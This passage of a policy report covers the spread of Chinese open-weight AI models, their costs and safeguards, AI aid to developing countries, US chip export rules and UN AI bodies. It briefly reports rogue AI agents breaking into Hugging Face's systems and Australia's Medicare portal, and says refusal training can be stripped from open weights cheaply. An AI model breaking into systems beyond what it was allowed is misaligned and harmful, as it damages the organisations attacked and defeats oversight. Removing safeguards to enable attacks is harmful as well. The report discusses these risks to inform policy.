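Companies' own totals can be much higher than other counts. Alibaba said in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derived models, according to Fortune (2026). In a report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 that month, still 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models.

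Downloads can greatly overstate use. Lambert and Brand count every request to the server that holds a model's files, so an automatic test that fetches a model 100 times a day adds 36,500 downloads a year without serving any customers. Such tests usually rely on small models, and models with fewer than a billion parameters have received 83 per cent of all downloads on Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). This raises Qwen's total because Alibaba publishes many small Qwen models. In February 2026, six of them had about as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

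Downloads can also understate use. A company may download a model once and copy it to thousands of machines, and cloud providers keep their own copies for customers. Hugging Face's figures leave out downloads from other libraries, such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs and many Chinese developers use. Lambert and Brand found the same trend in every other kind of data they could get, so the Chinese lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

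Models in these figures are grouped by where the developer is based, so the figures do not show where the users are. Hugging Face found that people tend to use models most in the region that produced them, at least in countries with a strong AI industry. A large share of Qwen's downloads could therefore come from China, and many others from programmers in rich countries. The figures are poor evidence that open models have narrowed the AI divide.

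### Paid traffic

OpenRouter is an online marketplace where programmers send requests to many companies' models, usually for a fee. It measures use in tokens, so its figures don't count downloads that nobody uses. Among the leading open models there, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. Long reports in *Chinese Open-Source Models Overtake the US in Downloads* that by July the six most popular models on the site, open or closed, were all Chinese, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. On Vercel, an American platform for building web applications, open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June.

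OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27 per cent of the open-model traffic. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter's figures don't include those purchases.

Token counts are also a poor guide to income. If a cheap model handles 70 million tokens at $10 per million and an expensive one handles 30 million at $50 per million, the cheap model has 70 per cent of the traffic but brings in $700, compared with $1,500 for the expensive one.

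### American companies that use Chinese models

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), issued in November by the two House chairs, both Republicans, covers a few companies in more detail. The inquiry examined where the models come from, how their developers trained them and whether the United States offers a good enough alternative. Three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff.

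Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

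DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It counted those on which it had spent at least $5,000 for computing and operation, so its total spending on them could be as low as $125,000, very little for a company of its size. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would not include their use of these models. Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges could in principle all come from a model it downloaded once.

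The report is good evidence of what these companies do, because the details come from their own documents, but weaker evidence of how common the practice is. The chairs call the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). They also cite a 41 per cent share of downloads, but this matches Hugging Face's figure from March and probably isn't independent confirmation.

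The chairs compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American telephone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. The comparison works best for products like Composer 2, whose customers may not know which model they are using. It works less well for DoorDash, which estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The chairs also accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk that users' data will be sent to China.

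The committees' 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. Chinese industry experts had already called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026). The experts have a point about costs, at least until the United States has an equally good alternative, because the best American open-weight model was only tenth in the latest ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

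### What a Chinese model costs

Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs $2 per million tokens it reads and $10 per million it writes, a third less than Moonshot charged for Kimi K3. In July, Anthropic charged $5 per million written tokens for Haiku 4.5, $25 for Opus 4.5 through 4.8, and $50 for its most expensive model.

Suppose a company writes 250,000 summaries a day, as Airbnb does, and each is 300 tokens long. That makes 75 million written tokens a day. Leaving out the cost of reading the cases, the company would pay:

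| Model | Price per million written tokens | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $5 | $375 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $10 | $750 |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | $25 | $1,875 |
| Anthropic's most expensive model | $50 | $3,750 |

Chinese models are not always cheaper, since Kimi costs 60 per cent less than Opus but twice as much as Haiku. Buyers also have to compare quality. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But on ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild whole programs, it scored 31.5 per cent, against 65.0 for a leading commercial model. Kimi's price advantage over Opus would disappear if Kimi needed two and a half times as many tokens to do the same job.

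If a company runs an open-weight model itself, it pays for chips, electricity and engineers instead of paying a provider per token. This tends to be cheaper only if the company keeps the chips busy.

### The case against publishing weights

The developer of a closed model keeps some control after release. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix the model for every user at once. It can also look for suspicious patterns in customers' requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this for copies that people have already downloaded.

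Trained refusals give little protection, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals through further training. Doing this to Z.ai's newest open-weight model cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report. In September, an American developer found that the same model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That developer competes with Z.ai, but the chairs write that NIST also rated the model as the most capable open-weight one so far for cyberattacks.

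Developers' inability to see misuse may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Someone who plans an attack with a model running on their own computer leaves no record with the developer, so the developer cannot warn the victim or learn from failed attempts. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House chairs cite. If the attacker ran the model privately, DeepSeek could not have detected the misuse.

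Hall says in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. This is a serious problem for the safety-led approach. The EU's AI Act covers open-weight models that pose systemic risk, but a developer can only reduce those risks before it publishes the weights.

### What defenders of open release reply

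With open weights, outsiders can examine a model without asking its developer. They can look for hidden behaviour, repeat a government's tests or adapt the model for work that a closed service refuses to do. Hugging Face needed a model for such work in July 2026, after an agent built with OpenAI's technology broke into its systems. Leading American models declined to analyse the attack data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, according to *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026).

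Some accounts exaggerate GLM-5.2's role. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, says the model contained the rogue agent, but Hugging Face said only that it had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack. The case still shows that strict safeguards can hinder defenders. Developers of closed models could reduce the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version, though a small company under attack may not have time to apply.

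Another reply is that open release prevents a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone needs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that a technology company should not hand its core abilities to a system it cannot control. He also criticises American laboratories for building in silos (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). Delangue's company makes its money from open models, but its data partly support him. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, while industry's share fell from about 70 per cent to 37 per cent.

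Downloads are still highly concentrated among the most popular models, however. The top 200 models account for nearly half of Hugging Face's downloads, and Qwen alone accounts for about four-fifths of the downloads of Chinese models that Lambert and Brand counted. Open release gives many more people control over how a model is used than over who builds the next one.

Defenders also point out that people misuse closed models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and entered Australia's Medicare portal both came from closed developers. Account checks on closed models fail too. Three American security agencies concluded in September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, collecting the stronger models' answers in bulk to train other models. According to the House chairs, the developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks.

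That example also shows the advantage of a closed service, since the companies had records that could reveal the copying. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model without leaving such records. It is more useful to compare what a new open model lets people do with what they could already do with existing ones. The first open model that can reliably break into a bank adds a great deal of danger, while a weak model adds almost nothing, even if people can easily alter it.

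### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

Moonshot tried to deal with this problem in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, both in reinforcement learning and in an earlier stage. The model starts from the same base as Kimi K3 but has had much more training, largely by reinforcement learning. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) linked the removal to growing fears about AI-powered hacking.

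Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the released model with a version trained without them, using an in-house test in which models try to exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with hacking material | 90.5% | No |
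| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | Yes |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 per cent of tasks to 19 per cent. But they removed only about a sixth of the 57.2 points that the other training had added to Kimi K3's score. This is probably because a model trained to write and repair complicated software also learns much of what it needs to attack such software. Removing data might work better for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as growing a particular virus.

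Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, not to make the model harmless. By its own figures, it succeeded. The unmodified version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model by almost five points, but the released version scored almost five points below it, so a criminal looking for the best free hacking model would have had little reason to choose Kimi.

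A safeguard of this kind is harder to undo than a refusal. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so a user only has to remove the refusals. To restore Kimi's missing skill, a user has to find suitable material and train the model on it. Such material is easy to find online, so the value of the cuts depends on how much the extra training costs. If that is close to the $4,400 it cost to remove the refusals from Z.ai's model, the cuts will stop only casual users.

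The cuts also don't help anyone withdraw the model or monitor its use. But they show that developers can release a model openly without publishing everything they can build. A safety institute could check the result by running the same test on the published weights and then trying to restore the missing skill.

### Open and closed developers in both countries

Open-weight models also have support in the West, so the common contrast between an open China and a closed West is only partly accurate. The Trump administration's 2025 action plan supported them, and OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, IBM and France's Mistral have all published some. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, with 37.8 million downloads, compared with 24.8 million for DeepSeek-R1, the most popular of the largest models. The House chairs, who want to keep Chinese models out of government,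 object mainly to where the models come from, and they want the United States to publish more of its own.

Chinese companies' openness is also recent. Baidu and Moonshot kept most of their models closed until 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. Baidu had no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Alibaba, which has published more than 460 open-weight models, kept its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed in November 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

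Developers can attach conditions to published weights too. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls Kimi K3's licence restrictive, and the House chairs write that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Meta has long had a similar rule for very large companies that use its Llama models. The Chinese institute's distinction between unconditional Chinese releases and conditional American ones is therefore out of date.

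China's leading developers have released the weights of many of their strongest models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their strongest models only as closed services. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that America's bet on frontier models could lose ground to cheaper open-weight models. But this difference comes from business decisions, which companies can change quickly.

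### Whether open release pays

García Herrero doubts that China's companies can afford the strategy. If anyone can run a model, its developer cannot charge much more than the cost of running it, because another company can offer the same model for less. Fierce competition, which the Chinese call *neijuan* or "involution", reduces profits further. García Herrero notes that listed Chinese AI companies have remained unattractive investments despite technical breakthroughs.

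The House chairs see low profits as part of a plan. They write that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, and have begun to raise money from users who now depend on them. García Herrero's argument suggests that this will be difficult with models people have already downloaded, since nobody has to pay for those again. Developers can earn more by keeping the next model closed or attaching stricter terms to it, and Qwen4-Max and the Kimi K3 licence look like early signs of both.

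For a country that relies on these models, the commercial problem may matter more than the political one. A health ministry that builds its services on a free model can keep using that model indefinitely, but it may have to pay for the next version or go without it. The ministry can limit this risk by building systems that work with models from several developers, as DoorDash seems to have done for most of its uses.

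### Censorship inside the weights

Some Chinese developers train their models to meet the country's rules on political content. The effects of that training are in the weights, so every downloaded copy includes them, and US government tests have detected them. The House chairs warn that a company using a foreign model brings in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it.

According to Bot Mutiny, independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. This could be an accidental result of how the models were trained rather than deliberate sabotage.

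Users can alter this training for the same reason they can remove safeguards. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But retraining takes skill and money, and users first have to know about the problem. Customers of a product like Composer 2 may not know it contains a Chinese model, which is a good argument for the chairs' proposed bill of materials.

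Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) worry in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that cheap open-weight models will also entrench Chinese standards. Veronika Blablová suggests in the CEIAS collection that China's norms might spread more through its models and infrastructure than through WAICO's documents. The models could plausibly shape technical habits, such as which software tools a country's engineers learn. They are less likely to shape law, because a government can run Qwen in its hospitals and still adopt rules like the EU's.

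## What developing countries are offered, and what has been delivered

China offers developing countries short training courses, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system, mostly as aid. The United States mostly offers to help its companies sell them American chips, models and software. It also restricts exports of advanced chips, and for 18 days in June 2026 it barred foreigners from two frontier models. By early December 2026, China had held some courses and installed a working system in Djibouti, while the United States had chosen the sellers for its programme and was opening applications for individual deals. European, British and UN programmes are older but fairly small.

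### Chinese training places

On 17 July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year. If WAICO's 38 signatories shared them equally, each would get

1,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 26 places a year

However, the offer is open to developing countries in general, and shared among about 130 of them, it would come to fewer than eight places each. Twenty-six trained officials a year might make a real difference to Lesotho's government but would make little to Indonesia's. The pledge is also small by China's standards. In 2024 China promised African countries 60,000 training places in all subjects over three years, or 20,000 a year.

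A course that China ran three months before the pledge gives some idea of what a place involves. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026) describes two weeks in Shanghai for 21 people from 12 countries, including Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda. Eighteen lecturers covered subjects such as steel production, health care, smartphones and technical standards, and the group visited the payments company Ant Group. At that size, China would need about 48 courses a year to fill 1,000 places. This is feasible because several ministries run such courses, and a World Internet Conference article (2026) mentions new ones this year for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries.

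Two weeks of lectures is enough time to introduce officials to the subject and to possible suppliers, but not to train them as engineers. The two talks listed under safety and governance covered public administration and information management, which would not prepare anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. Another lecturer, from a school of Marxism, discussed AI and China's governance model. Several participants told the organisers that they saw the course as a starting point and wanted joint research, though as guests they may have been reluctant to criticise it.

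Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee of the UN's intellectual property agency, told Wu (2026), a reporter for Chinese state television, that the 5,000 training places were "a real number that will have to be met". The places will be easy to count, but finding out whether the training helped would mean asking employers a year later what the participants do differently.

### Cooperation centres

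Xi also promised to develop AI application centres with six regional groups: ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American bloc CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. Some of this work had already begun. Basu lists a China–BRICS centre, set up in Shanghai in January 2025, and a China–Laos centre, and expects China to use WAICO to expand the network. Centres that existed before the pledge should not be counted as new.

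The existing centres and projects differ widely. The World Internet Conference article describes a translation centre in Malaysia, built by Chinese and local companies, that handles more than 130 languages for ASEAN. It also describes a 5,300-hectare farming project in Mozambique that uses drones and Chinese satellite navigation, and urban security systems in Pakistan. The author, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, presents all of these as cooperation for development, although a protester in Pakistan might see the security systems very differently from how a farmer in Mozambique sees the farming project. The article gives no costs or results.

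The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's members had already agreed in September 2025 to work together on AI infrastructure, training and investment. The text, published in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, makes financial support for projects voluntary and does not specify an amount.

### The weather-warning system

The best-documented Chinese delivery is MAZU, an AI system that warns of extreme weather. China donated a version to Djibouti in July 2025, and it went into operation that December, according to the China Meteorological Administration's *MAZU-Djibouti 2.0 delivered to the Republic of Djibouti* (2026). In July 2026 China handed over an upgrade that forecasts three days ahead, updates every six hours, and divides the map into squares 3 kilometres wide instead of 9. The upgrade should enter service by the end of 2026, according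 to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026).

Xi promised to enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-supported early warning system, within five years. Weather agencies in more than 40 countries had already used it through the cloud, according to the Gansu Provincial Government's *China boosts global climate cooperation with AI-supported early warning system*, and China Daily's *Chinese solution provides 'early warnings for all'* reported trials in 35 countries and regions. The pledge is therefore meaningful only if it covers more than online access, such as customised versions of the system. *Upgraded MAZU to enhance forecasting* (Zhao, 2026) describes the versions that China delivered to Jordan and Sri Lanka in April.

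These accounts all come from Chinese official bodies and state media. They are fairly good evidence that the system exists and that Djibouti has it, but weak evidence that it saves lives. An independent evaluation would compare the system's warnings with the weather that followed and with the forecasts Djibouti could already get elsewhere, and check whether the warnings reached people in time.

### The American export programme

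The American offer is mainly commercial. Under a 2025 executive order, groups of companies assemble packages that include hardware, data, models, security and applications, and the government promotes these packages abroad. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November it chose the first 33. It now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because a later order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

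American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a "menu", and the sellers will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). In a second phase, open since 30 November, companies can apply for support for a single deal without offering the full package. This may suit poorer countries better, since a health ministry that needs one diagnostic tool has little use for a full set of American technology.

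Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so if it wins a contract in another, it will be hard to tell whether the programme made the difference. The number of sales would be an incomplete measure of the American programme, just as the number of training places is for the Chinese one. The better test is whether the American programme brings in buyers who could not otherwise have afforded the technology.

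The United States offers some direct help. In February 2026 the White House announced a Tech Corps, which would send volunteers with technical skills abroad through the Peace Corps. But the Trump administration has closed USAID, the main American aid agency, and Basu notes that it also withdrew from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cybersecurity skills.

### Licences for chips

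An American package is of little use to a country that cannot get the chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that these countries pose a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which chips are passed on illegally. Singapore and Thailand had not signed the WAICO agreement by early August, so the list does not look like a punishment for joining.

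The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. This closes a gap in the older controls, which stopped Chinese developers from buying the chips but not from renting them in Malaysia.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Whatever the security reasons, this difference makes it harder for Malaysia to own the computers it depends on.

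Richer buyers can sometimes negotiate. That same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal that cleared the way for exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars to Qatar, one of the world's wealthiest countries per person (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

Malaysia has a lot to lose, as it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but he refused to extend it to companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). "We have no other choice", he said, if Malaysia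 wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. Within days he told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the restrictions, which could affect tens of thousands of jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

### The 18-day ban on two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said it had to cut off access to both models to comply. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown called the order "without precedent" because it was based on concerns about foreign military intelligence but applied to every foreigner, whatever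 their country or purpose (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

The US government first restored Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The order lasted 18 days, which was long enough to harm a Kenyan company that had built its service on Fable 5, even though neither the company nor Kenya had done anything wrong.

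Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will eventually let different countries use different versions of the same American model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule is a partial precedent. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, it aimed to keep a middle tier of countries at least a generation behind the frontier. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November, but the June order shows that a later administration was briefly willing to go further.

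Companies impose limits too. OpenAI serves only the countries on a published list, which includes most of Central Asia but not Russia or Belarus, according to okhodjaev's newsletter post *The Access List*.

### European, British and UN programmes

In November 2023 Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for AI projects, beginning in Africa. Their goals included at least eight research laboratories at African universities. Spread over five years and Africa's 54 countries, that would be about £300,000 per country per year, enough for a small research team. Britain has since decided to cut its aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027, so the programme may be hard to repeat.

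Germany's FAIR Forward programme, which began in 2019, works in seven countries, including Rwanda and Indonesia. In Rwanda it supported a public collection of more than 2,000 hours of spoken Kinyarwanda, which any developer can use to build speech software. The result is modest, but it does not tie Rwanda to a German supplier. The EU's Global Gateway is far larger, with a target of €300 billion in investment by 2027, but it covers roads, energy and health as well as digital projects, so the total is a poor guide to spending on AI.

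The closest UN equivalent to China's training pledge is the ITU-led AI Skills Coalition, which aimed to train 10,000 people in 2025. That would average about 52 people for each of the ITU's 194 member states, twice China's figure per WAICO signatory. But much of the coalition's teaching is online. A short online course costs far less than two weeks in Shanghai, and participants probably make fewer contacts.

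In February 2026 Guterres also called for a $3 billion global fund for AI capacity in developing countries. If governments and companies contributed the money, it would come to about $23 million for each of 130 countries, far more than the training programmes provide.

| Offer | Announced | Funded or approved | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese training | 5,000 places over five years | No budget in Xi's announcement | Short courses, including one for 21 people before the pledge |
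| Chinese cooperation centres | Centres with six regional groups | No budget in Xi's announcement | BRICS and Laos centres, both older than the pledge |
| MAZU | Use by 30 countries over five years | Donated to Djibouti | Working in Djibouti since December 2025 |
| American exports | Full packages and single deals | First 33 groups of sellers approved | Promotion of packages only beginning |
| British-led AI programme | At least eight African laboratories, among other goals | £80 million pledged by all partners | Needs checking laboratory by laboratory |
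| German language data | Open data for local languages | German aid budget | Over 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda speech |
| UN fund | $3 billion target | Depends on voluntary payments | Nothing until donors pay |

### The record of the Digital Silk Road

China's longest-running comparable program is the Digital Silk Road, launched in 2015 as the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative. Chinese companies have exported 5G networks, facial recognition and other systems to Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America, and people use the networks every day. Basu, who is critical of Beijing's aims, accepts that these products are often cheaper and easier to install than Western ones.

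The benefits of Huawei's "safe city" surveillance systems are hard to establish. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of CSIS, a Washington research institute, examined the systems in 2019. Huawei claimed that crime had fallen by 46 per cent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. Kenyan police figures showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi, and by 2017 reported crime there was higher than before the installation. These figures are a good reason to distrust a supplier's own account of its results, though they do not prove that the cameras failed, because many other things affect crime.

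Basu also mentions allegations that Chinese companies left hidden access for spying. In the best-known case, *Le Monde* reported in 2018 that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied the report, and the African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei in 2019. Either its officials did not believe the report, or they thought the price and service were worth the risk.

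This record is most relevant to projects that include equipment. A data centre or a city's cameras can last for a decade and need the supplier's parts and engineers. Djibouti's new warning terminal, with its built-in forecasting models and special chips, is a small example. The record is less relevant to training, which leaves no equipment behind, and to downloaded models, which a government can run without the developer. Debt is also a smaller concern with donated systems and courses than with networks financed by Chinese loans.

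### Dependence on either supplier

An article on the Indian site Policy Circle, *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America*, argues that dependence on Chinese AI will grow through compatibility and accumulated technical choices more than through debt. Even well-meant training can add to that dependence, because people tend to buy what they know how to use.

The argument applies at least as well to the American packages. A government that buys its hardware, models, security and applications from one group of companies may find it hard to replace any one part. According to the same article, a provider of closed models can change their price, conditions or availability. In June, Washington showed that it could do so too. China has not cut access to its models in a comparable way, but in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.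 Buyers therefore have little reason to assume that China would never cut access to its models.

Many governments are trying to build their own systems instead. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 "sovereign AI" projects. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, argues that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone. Most of the projects will need imported chips, so they reduce dependence on foreign models more than on foreign hardware.

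Using both Chinese and American suppliers is a cheaper precaution, but it works only if each can replace the other. Singapore has built part of its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen, but a Singaporean company that wants the most advanced American chips to run Qwen now needs a licence from Washington.

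## Where the two sides already meet in the United Nations and in direct talks

The United States and China backed each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024, but in February 2026 the United States voted against the proposed members of a new UN scientific panel, while China voted for them. Direct talks have gone better. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. American officials said that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, they also reached understandings on safety measures and military AI, but the Chinese account of the meeting mentions neither. These arrangements create no legal duties, and there is little public evidence that they have changed how anyone builds or uses AI.

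### The General Assembly's resolutions

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265, its first resolution devoted to AI. The United States proposed it, and more than 120 of the 193 member states co-sponsored it, including China. The resolution encourages governments to develop safeguards for AI systems and calls on them not to use systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. It also asks richer countries to help poorer ones get access to the technology.

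On 1 July, the General Assembly then adopted China's Resolution 78/311 on AI capacity building. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. It calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, and China later used similar language in the WAICO agreement. Both resolutions leave out military uses of AI.

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and neither of these two included a way to check compliance. China did take steps that fit its own resolution. In September 2024 it promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025, and that December it and Zambia founded a group of countries at the UN to promote capacity building. Also in September, the US State Department announced a partnership with large technology companies, worth more than $100 million, to widen access to AI. But governments tend to propose resolutions about things they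 already want to do, so these programmes might have existed anyway. The later change in American policy is stronger evidence of how little the resolutions constrain governments. Trump took office six months after the United States co-sponsored China's text, and his administration closed the country's main aid agency and rejected global governance of AI.

| Decision | Date | Result | United States | China |
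|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
| Resolution 78/311, on capacity building | July 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Co-sponsored it | Proposed it |
| Resolution 79/325, creating a scientific panel and a dialogue | August 2025 | Adopted without a vote | Did not force a vote | Did not force a vote |
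| Appointment of the panel's members | February 2026 | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Against | For |

### The UN's scientific panel

Resolution 79/325 created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The idea came from an advisory group that Guterres appointed in 2023, with members from both American and Chinese institutions. Governments accepted it in principle in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and then spent almost a year negotiating the details.

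The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people applied for the first panel. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

The nationality rule requires the panel to have members from at least 20 countries. It allows the United States and China only four of the 40 seats between them, although their companies train most frontier models. This should make the panel more credible in countries that feel left out, but it limits how many members have worked closely with the most advanced systems. The panel can consult outside experts, but it has no right to inspect a model or demand a company's data.

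The American delegate opposed the appointments in February 2026 and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Many American allies voted in favour, along with China and Russia. The 117 votes in favour came from about 61 per cent of the membership, and 72 countries did not vote. The result shows that very few governments shared Washington's objection strongly enough to vote against the panel, but not that enthusiasm for it was nearly universal.

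The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend particular policies. Its members review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments do not have to agree on the AI panel's wording, whereas they approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. This protects the AI panel from pressure over individual sentences, but also makes it easier for governments to ignore conclusions they never accepted.

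The panel was due to present its first report to the Global Dialogue in July 2026, about five months after the Assembly appointed its members. That was long enough to collect existing research but hardly long enough to settle disagreements among researchers. The panel's limits also matter more in AI than in most sciences, because companies hold much of the best evidence. METR could estimate the pace of Anthropic's research only because Anthropic let METR's staff in, and the UN panel has no comparable arrangement with any developer.

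### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue is open to every UN member and also involves companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, the same month China founded WAICO, and the next is due in New York in 2027. Resolution 79/325 gives it an agenda that includes safe and trustworthy systems, capacity building, human rights, open-source models and making different countries' rules compatible.

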